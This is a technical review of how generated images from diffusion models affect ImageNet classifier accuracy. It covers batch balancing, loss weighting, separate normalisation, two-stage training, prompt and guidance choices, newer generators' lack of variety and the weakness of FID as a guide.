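| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose at a ratio where the Imagen mixtures had almost lost their advantage. If Huang and colleagues kept the fixed-size epochs of the CIFAR recipe they followed, longer training can't explain the rise. But they didn't vary training length, and both networks started from weights pretrained on other images. The networks' accuracy without attack was also well below what ordinary training achieves, so they had more room to improve than the classifiers in the Imagen experiment.

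## Treating real and generated images differently during training

Someone with nine generated images for every photograph doesn't have to give them nine tenths of the influence on the classifier. Suppose the training software uses a batch share of q and multiplies the loss of every generated image by a weight λ. If both kinds of image otherwise affect the network equally strongly, the generated images account for this much of each update:

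generated influence = λq/(λq + 1 − q)

If 90% of the pool is generated, random batches with no weighting (λ = 1) give generated images 90% of the total weight in the loss. Making half of each batch generated and setting λ = 0.6 lowers their share to 37.5%, however many images the generator makes.

### Balanced sampling

To balance the batches, the software keeps photographs and generated images in separate lists and draws a fixed number from each, for example 512 of each for a batch of 1,024. If the total amount of training stays the same, adding more generated images then doesn't reduce how many times the model trains on each photograph.

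Random replacement, which swaps each photograph for a generated image with a fixed probability during training, has a similar effect. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* that this takes about as much computation as training on photographs alone, whereas pooling five generated images per photograph makes the training set six times as large. After comparing the methods, they still chose pooling for their small datasets, one of which had 25 photographs per ImageNet class. The larger pooled set may have helped partly by making training longer.

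A third variant alternates whole batches of real and generated images. *Gen2Det* (2023) uses it for object detection, where simply mixing the two kinds of image made the detector worse.

### Loss weights

A loss weight λ below 1 reduces the effect of each generated image without changing how often it is used in training. The software computes the cross-entropy for every image, multiplies it by λ if the image is generated, and adds up the results. Lowering λ doesn't leave space in the batch for more photographs, as using fewer generated images would. A generated image with a weight of 0.1 takes as much computing time as a photograph.

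*Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?* (2022) describes another version for tasks with few photographs. Each training step uses one batch of 32 photographs and another of 512 generated images, and adds the two losses with equal weight. If each loss is the average over its batch, as is usual, each photograph counts 16 times as much as a generated image, and the generated images have half the total influence although they make up 94% of the samples.

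### Separate batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature inside the network:

output = γ × (value − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

The network learns γ and β. During training, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch and keeps running averages of them for test time.

When a batch mixes real and generated images, its normalisation statistics combine the two groups. If a feature averages 1.0 on photographs and 1.4 on generated images, a batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1.2, so normalisation no longer centres the photographs. The network can partly adapt because the offset is the same throughout training, but its later layers still receive inputs with two different centres.

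With separate normalisation, each layer computes one mean and standard deviation for the photographs in a batch and another for the generated images. It also keeps separate running averages, γ and β for each kind of image. All other weights are shared, and at test time the network uses only the running averages, γ and β for photographs. Transformers such as DeiT normalise each image on its own, so they don't mix statistics from photographs and generated images.

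### Yu et al.'s experiment

Yu et al. combined all three methods and added the generated images to the full ImageNet training set. They generated the images with an off-the-shelf latent diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion.

GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote the prompts. It first listed possible meanings for each class name, such as a bird or a machine for "crane", and CLIP picked the meaning that best matched the class's photographs. GPT-3.5 then wrote 600 descriptions per class, each specifying foreground objects, background, lighting and camera angle. Half the generated images showed these descriptions as photographs. The rest were each in one of 60 art styles, such as watercolour or embroidery. The guidance scale was 2.0, and the team shrank the images from 1,024 to 256 pixels wide.

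Generated images made up about half of each training batch and had a loss weight of 0.6. The ResNets also normalised real and generated images separately. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. The last column shows the gains Azizi and colleagues obtained with 1.2 million images from their fine-tuned Imagen.

| Network | Generated images | Photographs only | With generated images | Gain | Gain with Imagen |
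|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.2 million | 76.74% | 79.27% | +2.53 | +1.78 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.2 million | 79.01% | 80.76% | +1.75 | +1.59 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.2 million | 79.28% | 81.05% | +1.77 | +1.56 |
| DeiT-S | 7.2 million | 78.97% | 81.32% | +2.35 | +1.52 |
| DeiT-B | 2.4 million | 81.79% | 82.99% | +1.20 | +1.04 |
| DeiT-L | 2.4 million | 82.22% | 83.53% | +1.31 | +0.83 |

Yu et al. emphasise that their ResNets were 0.9 to 1.1 points more accurate than those trained with Imagen's images, but their ResNets were also more accurate when trained on photographs alone. Relative to each team's photograph-only baseline, Yu et al.'s gain was larger by 0.75 points for the ResNet-50 and by only about 0.2 for the two deeper ResNets, and they used six times as many generated images.

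The DeiT-B result has the opposite problem. All three DeiT baselines match those of Azizi et al. exactly, so Yu et al. probably took them from the earlier paper. When Yu et al. trained DeiT-B on photographs with their own recipe, it reached only 81.28%, which would make the gain 1.71 points instead of 1.20.

The ResNet-50's accuracy rose as the number of generated images grew to 7.2 million, six times the size of ImageNet, and then stayed roughly level up to 12 million. By contrast, the Imagen mixtures had lost about a point at six generated images per photograph. Most of the ResNet-50's gain came from the first 2.4 million generated images, which brought it to 78.93%, and the next 4.8 million added only 0.34 points. The ResNet-152 scored 81.05% with both 2.4 million and 7.2 million.

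Longer training may account for some of the gain. Yu et al. trained their ResNets for 130 epochs but don't define an epoch for the mixtures. They limited the two larger transformers to 2.4 million generated images because using more would have taken too long, which suggests that an epoch covered the whole enlarged set. If so, the ResNets with 7.2 million generated images were trained on each photograph more than 400 times, compared with 130 for the baseline. Yu et al. report that training beyond 130 epochs brought no improvement, but they give no figures and don't mention a baseline trained for close to 400 epochs. The best ResNet-50 that Yuan and colleagues trained on photographs alone reached 79.6%, slightly above Yu et al.'s 79.27%.

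### Which changes helped

Yu et al. tested separate normalisation with 2.4 million generated images.

| Network | Shared normalisation | Separate normalisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.32% | 78.93% | +0.61 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.92% | 80.34% | +0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.43% | 81.05% | +0.62 |

Separate normalisation accounts for a little over a quarter of the ResNet-50's gain at this budget. The effect is small compared with the apparent noise. Another experiment with what seem to be the same ResNet-50 settings gave 78.51% instead of 78.93%. But all three networks improved, so the benefit is probably real. It may be larger here than it would be with realistic images alone, because half the generated images were deliberately unlike photographs. Separate normalisation isn't essential, since the transformers gained from the generated images without it.

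Accuracy was highest with a batch share of 0.5 and lower at 0.7. The loss weight λ mattered much less. Accuracy hardly changed between λ = 0.2 and λ = 1, which corresponds to a generated influence of 17% to 50%. This fits the averaging model, in which a wide range of weights gave nearly the same error. Yu et al. chose λ = 0.6 using the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, then kept it for the other networks. That choice could have inflated the ResNet-50's result, but not by much if accuracy barely depends on λ.

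The batch share may matter more because it also determines how often the classifier sees photographs. With the same total training, raising the share of generated images from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the passes per photograph by 40%. It also raises the generated images' influence from 37.5% to 58% if λ stays at 0.6, and the tests can't separate the two effects.

### Did fine-tuning cause the earlier decline?

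Yu et al. blame fine-tuning for the falling accuracy of classifiers trained on the Imagen mixtures. They argue that fine-tuning makes the generator fit ImageNet too closely, so its images become repetitive and the classifier overfits to them. As evidence, they compare examples from a few classes, where the Imagen images have less varied backgrounds and poses. They couldn't test the claim directly because the fine-tuned Imagen and its images were not public.

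The later experiment differed from the earlier one in many other ways. Azizi and colleagues describe no special treatment of generated images during training, so the table is based on the assumption that they pooled real and generated images and treated them the same.

| | Azizi and colleagues | Yu et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Imagen | Latent diffusion model |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Yes | No |
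| Prompts | Class names | Varied descriptions and styles |
| Guidance scale | 1.25 in the first stage | 2.0 |
| Batch share | Up to 90% | About 50% |
| Loss weight | 1 | 0.6 |
| Batch normalisation | Shared | Separate |

The comparison therefore shows that the changes together avoid the decline, but not that leaving out fine-tuning was the reason. Other results make that explanation doubtful. Azizi and colleagues had also fine-tuned Imagen's first stage, and its 64-pixel images kept improving accuracy as more were added, up to nine per photograph. The larger images were enlarged from that stage's pictures, so they should have had much the same poses and backgrounds. If repetitive content had caused the decline, some of the damage should have appeared at 64 pixels too, although the greater room for improvement at that size could have hidden it.

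Fine-tuned generators can also keep providing useful images as the training set grows. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on images from their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, accuracy was still rising when the training set was ten times the size of ImageNet. Generators without fine-tuning do not always improve accuracy. Azizi and colleagues cite two earlier papers that trained ImageNet classifiers with images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion and found no improvement on the standard validation set.

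Balanced sampling is a simpler explanation for the level curve. In the averaging model with V = 1 and B = 1.3, fixing the generated influence at 37.5% gives an error of 0.71 with one generated image per photograph, 0.60 with six and 0.59 with ten. Pooling the same images gives 0.83, 1.10 and 1.17. With a fixed influence, error therefore falls and then levels off, even when pooling images from the same generator eventually does harm. The drop in accuracy at a batch share of 0.7 also suggests that too many generated images per batch can reduce accuracy without fine-tuning.

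Yu et al. may still be right that images from a fine-tuned generator help less. Adding images from Yuan et al.'s fine-tuned model raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, though from a higher baseline. To separate the explanations, researchers could train classifiers on images from a public generator with and without fine-tuning, using both pooled and balanced batches. If accuracy with balanced batches stayed level for the fine-tuned generator too, fine-tuning could not be the main cause of the decline.

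### Generated images first, photographs last

Balanced sampling limits the influence of generated images but keeps using them until training ends. In two-stage training, the classifier trains first on generated images and then on photographs alone, with the learning rate restarted between the stages. The generated images therefore affect the final classifier only through the starting point they provide for the second stage.

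*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* compares two-stage training, with generated data first and real data second, to random mixing. It studies the same linear regression setting as Dohmatob and colleagues, where real and generated inputs have the same distribution but their labels follow different rules. The model is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training by small updates, here with one example per update and each example used once. The updates shrink during training, and in two-stage training this schedule restarts when the real data begins.

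When real and generated data are mixed, the generated examples push the model towards the wrong rule throughout training, so the error floor of strong model collapse remains at any fixed generated share. Two-stage training, with generated data first and real data second, brings the error towards zero at the same share because the updates on real data gradually correct the first stage's mistakes. Reversing the order would leave the model near the wrong rule.

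A version with a single weight shows when the first stage helps. Let a be the distance between the initial weight and the correct one, δ the distance between the correct weights for real and generated data, and σ² the noise in the generated labels. After m generated examples, two-stage training beats training on the real examples alone exactly when

δ² + σ²/m < a²

The left side is the expected squared error after the first stage, and the right side is the squared error without it. For example, if a = 1, δ = 0.5 and σ² = 3, more than four generated examples are enough. If δ is 1 or more, no number is enough.

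Training on real data in the second stage shrinks the difference made by the first stage, whether that difference is a benefit or a harm. If each real example corrects 10% of the remaining error, only 1.5% of the initial difference in expected squared error is left after 20 examples. In models with many weights, the first stage matters mainly for the weights that real data correct slowly. For ImageNet, this suggests that a long second stage would remove most of the harm from generated images but also most of the benefit. A deep network might keep more of both, because the weights it has at the start of the second stage can affect which solution it reaches.

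Mixing real and generated images can still be better than two-stage training when real data are scarce and the gap between real and generated data is small. The generated examples help average out noise in mixed training, whereas the noise remaining after two-stage training depends mainly on the number of real examples. Two-stage training should do better when there is plenty of data and the gap persists. If the gap is larger than the initial error, training on real data alone is better than starting with generated data.

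The CIFAR-10 experiment accompanying the theory shows the same pattern. The test loss soon stopped falling with mixing, but it kept falling with two-stage training and ended slightly lower. However, the "synthetic" examples were real photographs labeled by a weak classifier, whereas generated images usually have roughly correct labels but look unrealistic. In a separate test with language models, pretraining on very poor generated text still hurt performance after training on up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) of real text, so the second stage doesn't always undo the damage.

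Direct comparisons on images also favour finishing with real data. In *R&D* (2026), a study of image segmentation, adding more generated images made results worse when they were merged with the real ones, but improved results when they were used for pretraining before a final stage on real images. *Dataset Augmentation by Mixing Visual Concepts* (2024) trained classifiers on pooled real and generated images from Caltech101, a small collection of photographs, then briefly on the photographs alone at a lower learning rate. This worked better than pooling alone or random replacement.

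There is little evidence on ImageNet itself. *AC3S* (2026) pretrained classifiers on 50,000 generated images from 50 classes before training them on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images, so the experiment provides little information about pretraining on much larger generated sets. A search found no experiment that pretrained on millions of generated images and then trained on all of ImageNet. Such an experiment could start with Yu et al.'s balanced batches and use only photographs for the last part of training, keeping the total number of samples unchanged.

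## How the image generator and its prompts change the curve

Balanced batches and loss weights limit the harm that generated images can do. How much a classifier can learn from the images depends on the generator, the prompts and the guidance scale. With Stable Diffusion and 1.3 million images, a poor choice of prompt and guidance scale can cut accuracy by more than half and can also stop further images from improving it.

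### Recognisable images and varied images

A useful set of generated tench images must show the right fish and vary in pose, place and lighting. Fan and colleagues measured these two properties separately for 54 combinations of generator, prompt style and guidance scale. For each combination, they generated 50 images per ImageNet class and ran them through a strong classifier that was trained on photographs and scored 86.2% on ImageNet.

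They call the first property recognisability. For each class, precision is the share of images classified as tench that came from a tench prompt, and recall is the share of images from tench prompts that the classifier labelled as tench. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Recognisability is the average F1 score over the 1,000 classes. Diversity is the standard deviation of the classifier's internal features among images of the same class, again averaged over classes.

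The team then trained a ViT-B on 1.3 million images from each combination. The table lists top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set for the models trained on Stable Diffusion images at different guidance scales.

| Guidance scale | Captions: recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy | Class names: recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.800 | 54.66% | 0.499 | 0.778 | 48.10% |
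| 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.04% | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.82% |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.705 | 54.10% | 0.697 | 0.644 | 44.91% |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.675 | 51.13% | 0.734 | 0.602 | 41.55% |
| 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.38% | 0.780 | 0.541 | 31.21% |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.621 | 33.59% | 0.787 | 0.524 | 26.13% |

Raising the guidance scale from 2 to 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, lowered accuracy by 14.7 points when the prompts were captions and by 16.6 when they were class names. The images became easier to recognise with each increase, so the likely cause is the loss of variety. Too little guidance can also lower accuracy. Classifiers trained on Imagen's images reached 58.52% at a guidance scale of 1 and 61.51% at 1.5, and the images were much more recognisable at 1.5.

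Prompts move the images along the same trade-off. All the rows below use Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2.

| Prompt | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence written by a language model | 0.315 | 0.850 | 38.42% |
| Class name, broader categories, random place | 0.381 | 0.836 | 43.91% |
| One of 80 templates ("a photo of the large tench") | 0.510 | 0.790 | 49.88% |
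| Class name, definition, random place | 0.524 | 0.758 | 46.18% |
| Class name, caption of an ImageNet photograph | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.04% |
| Class name alone | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.82% |
| Class name, definition | 0.615 | 0.696 | 45.05% |

Prompts written by a language model gave the most varied images but the worst classifier, presumably because so many of the images didn't show the intended object. But diversity and recognisability leave a lot of the difference in accuracy unexplained. Prompts with a definition and a random place matched the captions on diversity and came close on recognisability, yet accuracy was almost 9 points lower. The kind of variety probably matters, since captions describe settings where people photographed the object, while a random place can be implausible, such as an ice rink for a goldfish.

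Recognisability and diversity scores also don't explain the difference between generators. Imagen at a guidance scale of 1.5 scored 0.647 for recognisability and 0.719 for diversity, and Stable Diffusion with captions at a scale of 3 had similar scores of 0.655 and 0.705. But the classifier trained with Imagen's images was 7.4 points more accurate.

### Why a setting changes the slope

A comparison at 1.3 million images gives only one point on each curve. Fan and colleagues also trained classifiers on smaller and larger sets for some of the settings. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-V2, in percent.

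| Stable Diffusion setting | 125,000 images | 4 million images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, guidance 2 | 22.5 | 52.7 | 30.2 |
| 80 templates, guidance 2 | 19.6 | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Class names, guidance 2 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 22.0 |
| Class names, guidance 7.5 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 5.2 |

At 125,000 images, the four settings are within 3 points of each other, but at 4 million they are up to 27 points apart. The templates start last and overtake class names between 500,000 and 1 million images, so anyone choosing a prompt style from a small trial would have rejected them.

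An additional image helps only if it differs from the earlier ones. Suppose one setting can produce 200 distinct kinds of picture per class and another can produce 20,000, all equally likely. With 125 images per class, the first setting yields about 93 different kinds and the second about 125. With 4,000 images per class, the first yields all 200 and the second about 3,600. Low variety therefore reduces the benefit of generated images only a little at first but much more later, which looks like a flatter slope on logarithmic axes.

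These curves come from training sets without photographs. For mixtures, the averaging model roughly estimates the effect of a worse setting. With V = 1, doubling the squared domain gap B from 1.3 to 2.6 moves the turning point from about 0.6 to 0.2 generated images per photograph, and the break-even point from 3.3 to 0.6. The model represents variety poorly, so only the direction of these shifts is reliable.

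The best guidance scale also depends on the metric. With the 80 templates, test loss was lowest at a guidance scale of 1.25, but accuracy was highest at 2. Classifiers trained on more uniform images may be overconfident about photographs, which raises the loss even when the top prediction is correct.

### Classes that improve and classes that don't

Overall accuracy hides large differences between classes. Fan and colleagues fitted a separate scaling exponent k to each of the 1,000 classes, using Stable Diffusion with captions at a guidance scale of 2. They describe three groups:

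- "Easy" classes have a low loss from the beginning and keep improving.
- "Scaling" classes start badly but improve quickly as the set grows.
- "Poor" classes start badly and hardly improve.

Classes with more recognisable images tended to have a higher k, while diversity had almost no correlation with k. Across ten groups of classes sorted by k, average recognisability rose from each group to the next, while average diversity rose at first and then fell.

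This seems to conflict with the guidance results, where reduced variety caused most of the harm. The likely explanation is that the per-class analysis kept the prompts and guidance scale at a setting that already gave plenty of variety, so the classes differed mainly in whether the generator could draw them. A single class can also score high on diversity because some of its images are wrong, as when a "crane" class mixes birds and building machinery. Fan and colleagues suggest that their diversity measure is noisier for individual classes.

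The paper lists 40 poor classes for each of the three generators. Five appear on all three lists: European green lizard, night snake, eastern hog-nosed snake, tape player and space bar. But the lists otherwise differ. Nearly half of Muse's poor classes are dog breeds, while Imagen's list has no dog breeds and many household objects, such as can openers and toilet paper. Adding images from a second generator could therefore help with some classes where more images from the first would not.

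For some scaling classes, generated images did better than photographs. For bighorn sheep and spotlights, classifiers trained on generated images did better even with fewer than a million training images. Some of that lead may be luck, because each class has only 50 validation photographs and these two classes were picked as examples from 1,000 noisy curves. A class can also do well because the classifier has learned a competing class badly and so chooses that class too rarely.

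### Plain and varied prompts in a mixture

Yu et al. compared prompts by training two ResNet-50 classifiers on all of ImageNet plus generated images. One used images generated from the plain prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name, and the other used images generated from the paper's varied descriptions and art styles. Both used separate batch normalisation.

Varied prompts gave higher accuracy at every number of generated images from 1.2 million to 6 million, and the advantage grew with the number of images. The same happened on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the same classes. This is the result expected from the example with 200 and 20,000 kinds of picture, and it shows that prompts still affect the slope when the classifier also trains on photographs.

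The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt variety, because the varied prompts also came with a step that picked the right meaning of each class name. If the plain prompts lacked that step, some of their disadvantage came from images of the wrong objects.

A smaller test, with 2.4 million generated images, compared variety in scenes with variety in art styles. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set was 78.17% with realistic pictures in varied scenes, 77.95% with pictures in art styles, and 78.51% with half of each. These differences are about as large as the variation between apparently identical runs. The small gap between realistic and stylised pictures is surprising, because stylised pictures, such as an embroidered tench, look nothing like the test photographs.

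Even varied prompts eventually have to be reused. Yu et al. used the same 600 descriptions per class for both halves of the set. The ResNet-50's accuracy stopped rising at 7.2 million images, when each description had produced about six realistic pictures. This repetition may have contributed to the plateau, although balanced sampling would produce one too.

### Thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025

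All these experiments used generators from 2023 or earlier, or close relatives of them. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested whether newer generators produce better training data. In their 200-class experiment, they generated 500 images per class with each generator, using class names as prompts and a guidance scale of 2. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images for 80 epochs and tested it on 50 photographs per class.

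| Generator | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
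| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |

Every later model in the table is worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the decline over time is less consistent than Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe, since two of the 2024 models beat all three 2023 models by more than 8 points. Part of the apparent trend comes from fast versions, which developers distilled from their own full models to work in a few denoising steps. SDXL Turbo scored 20 points below SDXL, and Flux-schnell scored 3 points below Flux-dev. Without the three fast versions, the averages by year are 45.5%, 30.5%, 29.6% and 17.3%, but every year except 2024 then has only one or two models.

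The decline also appeared when the team reused images from five of the generators to train networks that locate or outline objects. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 again gave the best results, and those from Qwen-Image the worst.

Using a single guidance scale for all the models may have put some at a disadvantage, since the best scale differed between generators in Fan and colleagues' tests. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did much better without guidance in Bartkowiak and colleagues' test, even though they used all 1,000 classes. They had more images per class, which explains some of the difference but perhaps not all. Their low score with FLUX.2-klein suggests that the weakness of newer models isn't limited to one laboratory's set-up.

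### Texture, fine detail and coverage

Adamkiewicz and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the generated images by removing one kind of information at a time from both the generated images and the photographs. They then compared the accuracy of classifiers trained on each. If the removed information had caused the problem, the gap in accuracy should shrink.

The structure test replaced every picture with a depth map, which records how far away each point is and discards colour and texture. The texture test used BagNet, a network that looks only at 9 × 9 pixel patches and so cannot use overall shape. The gap to real data was much narrower with depth maps than with patches, so the generators reproduce shape better than texture. In a second pair of tests, classifiers trained on only the coarse patterns of light and dark came closer to real-data results than those trained on only the finest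 detail.

Some of this damage comes from the autoencoder. In its reconstruction test, the team trained classifiers on photographs that had only passed through an autoencoder. It ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two later models.

| Training images | Full image | Fine detail only | Coarse patterns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
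| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The three autoencoders do nearly the same damage, so they cannot explain why a classifier trained on Flux-dev's images scored 26 points worse than one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's. Autoencoder damage may explain part of Imagen's advantage over Stable Diffusion at similar recognisability and diversity, since Imagen works directly on pixels.

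The narrow range of some generators' images better explains the differences between generators. Besides coverage of the real photographs, the team measured density, which counts how many generated images fall close to them. High density with low coverage means that the images cluster around a few typical pictures. Many of the generators that produced poor classifiers had this pattern. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both measures, which suggests that their images had shifted away from photographs overall. SDXL, for example, tends towards an artistic style when the prompt doesn't specify one.

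The individual generated images are mostly fine, since a classifier trained on photographs recognised them fairly well, but classifiers trained on generated images did badly on photographs. In Fan and colleagues' terms, the newer models produce more recognisable but less varied images, much like those generated at a higher guidance scale. Images from the newer models often show one sharply lit object in the centre, against a plain or blurred background.

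In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) also report surprisingly little visual variation when they sample SDXL-Turbo or Flux-schnell repeatedly with the same prompt.

### How far detailed captions help

If a newer model generates the same typical tench each time it is given the prompt "tench", a longer prompt can specify a different image. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, describe every training photograph in two or three sentences covering the foreground, background and visible objects. They added the class name to the start of each description and generated one image per description.

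Coverage and accuracy both rose when captions replaced class names as prompts, especially for generators that had done badly with class names. Classifiers trained with images from Qwen-Image, Flux-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did well with captions, and their accuracy grew faster with the number of images than it did with class names. Following the prompt closely is a disadvantage when the prompt is one word, but it helps when the captions themselves supply the variety.

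Captions improved results on depth maps and coarse patterns but barely changed those on texture and fine detail. The improvement also depends on having many different captions, since the models that had gained most lost some of their faster growth when each caption was used to generate five images.

The team calls captions of real photographs a best case, but impractical for someone who has no photographs. Someone adding generated images to all of ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class to caption. That is enough to generate one image per photograph without repeating a caption. Generating nine per photograph requires either using each caption nine times or inventing new scenes, as Yu et al. did.

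### Why image-quality scores are weak guides

It would be convenient to choose a generator by a published score. The most common one, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the features of real and generated images, as computed by a standard network:

FID = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + trace(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here μᵣ and Σᵣ are the mean and covariance of the features for real images, and μ₉ and Σ₉ are those for generated ones. The formula doesn't use labels, so swapping the labels of all the tenches and school buses would leave FID unchanged but make the training set much worse.

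FID can also miss a loss of variety within classes. For example, suppose images are described by one feature and belong to two equally common classes. The photographs have class averages of −0.6 and +0.6, with a variance of 0.64 within each class. The generated images have class averages of −0.8 and +0.8, with a variance of 0.36 within each class. Both sets have an overall mean of 0 and an overall variance of 1, so FID is zero, even though the generated images vary far less within each class than the photographs do.

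*Multiclass non-Adversarial Image Synthesis, with Application to Classification from Very Small Sample* (2020) shows with real images that datasets with similar FID can produce classifiers with very different accuracy. One generator produced two such datasets, one with near-duplicates in each class and one with varied images. The classifier trained on the near-duplicates was much less accurate.

In Fan and colleagues' tests, FID correlated moderately with accuracy. It worsened as accuracy fell when Stable Diffusion's guidance scale was raised with class names or captions as prompts, but it failed to predict accuracy across different prompts and generators. Imagen at a guidance scale of 2 had the worst FID, 6.87, but the second-best accuracy, 60.58%. Stable Diffusion at a scale of 1.5 had almost the same FID with captions (2.40) as with class names and broader categories (2.46), yet accuracy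 differed by more than 9 points. LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, was even less useful for predicting accuracy. With class names, it moved only from 0.702 to 0.707 as guidance rose from 1.5 to 10 and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that, with class-name prompts, generators that scored higher on prompt-following tended to give worse classifiers. They used two scores: GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the requested objects, colours and positions, and CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text.

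Quality scores were also unreliable guides to classifier performance on other datasets. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) repainted generated images in the style of artworks. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy peaked when 80% of the images were restyled, but FID was lowest at a different percentage. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a comparison of two generators on more than 14,000 skin images, in which the one with better scores did not simply produce the better classifier.

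### Forecasts that rely on better generators

Fan et al. (2023) expected generated images to beat photographs in more classes as text-to-image models improved, and thought they might eventually do so across the whole ImageNet validation set. Yu et al. also suggested that future diffusion models may improve their results.

That forecast has so far failed for off-the-shelf generators prompted with class names. The earlier rise in classification accuracy scores came from generators trained on ImageNet itself, so as they improved, their output became more like the test images. Developers of general image models aim for attractive pictures that match the prompt, and progress towards that goal can make the pictures less varied and so less useful for training a classifier.

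The forecast is still plausible when captions are detailed and distinct, because newer models do improve with such captions, but the supply of good prompts then limits the curve. A forecast based on a generator's release date or FID therefore has little value unless it also specifies the prompts.

The 2026 results also don't settle what happens when generated images are mixed with real ones, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on generated images alone. BigGAN-deep's images once helped slightly when added to photographs, even though they were almost useless alone. A generator with a narrow range of images might still add something to ImageNet, though further images from it would probably stop helping early.

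Existing generators may be able to produce some of the lost variety. Harrington and colleagues adjust the random starting noise so that a batch of pictures is more varied. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) also increases variety, by changing the sampling process of models such as Flux, with little effect on how well the pictures match their prompts. If more varied sampling works the way captions do, it should make the curve steeper but not fix the faults in texture and fine detail.

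## Generating only the images the classifier still needs

More varied prompts make a generator less likely to repeat images. But even an image unlike the earlier ones adds little if the classifier already labels it correctly and confidently, and such images soon make up most of what the generator produces at random.

A one-dimensional example shows how fast this happens. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 where one class ends and another begins, using labelled examples at random positions. After N examples, the boundary lies in a gap about 2/N wide, between the nearest example on each side. A new example helps only if it lands in that gap. After 1,000 examples, that happens about once in 500 tries. Placing each example in the middle of the gap instead would halve the gap every time, so ten chosen examples would locate the boundary about as precisely as 2,000 random ones.

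In *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation*, Chan-Santiago and Shah (2026) measured this redundancy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They generated five batches of images with a diffusion transformer, each with ten images per class, and trained a classifier on one batch at a time. The classifier was 91% to 98% accurate on the other batches, so those batches added little to the one it was trained on.

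### Generating many images and discarding the easy ones

The older remedy is pruning, which means ranking the examples by difficulty and training only on the hard ones. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) calculated how much pruning can help a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The hard examples are those close to the boundary.

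With random examples, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/D, a power law. Keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples makes the error fall faster at first, but it then returns to the same power law. Discarding a larger fraction as the pool grows works better, and the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. But that number excludes the discarded examples, and the pool has to grow faster than the set kept from it. The extra growth matters little if the pool consists of photographs that people have already collected, but every image in a generated pool takes computing time to make.

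The gain also depends on an accurate ranking. If the boundary used for ranking is tilted 10° from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20°, the limit is 46%. When examples are scarce, keeping the easy ones works better, because they show roughly where the boundary lies.

Sorscher and colleagues found better-than-power-law scaling on ImageNet photographs too, but most of the ten rankings they compared worked poorly. The best ones let them discard about 20% of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by such rankings generally fails when it keeps 30% or less of the data, where the gains should be largest.

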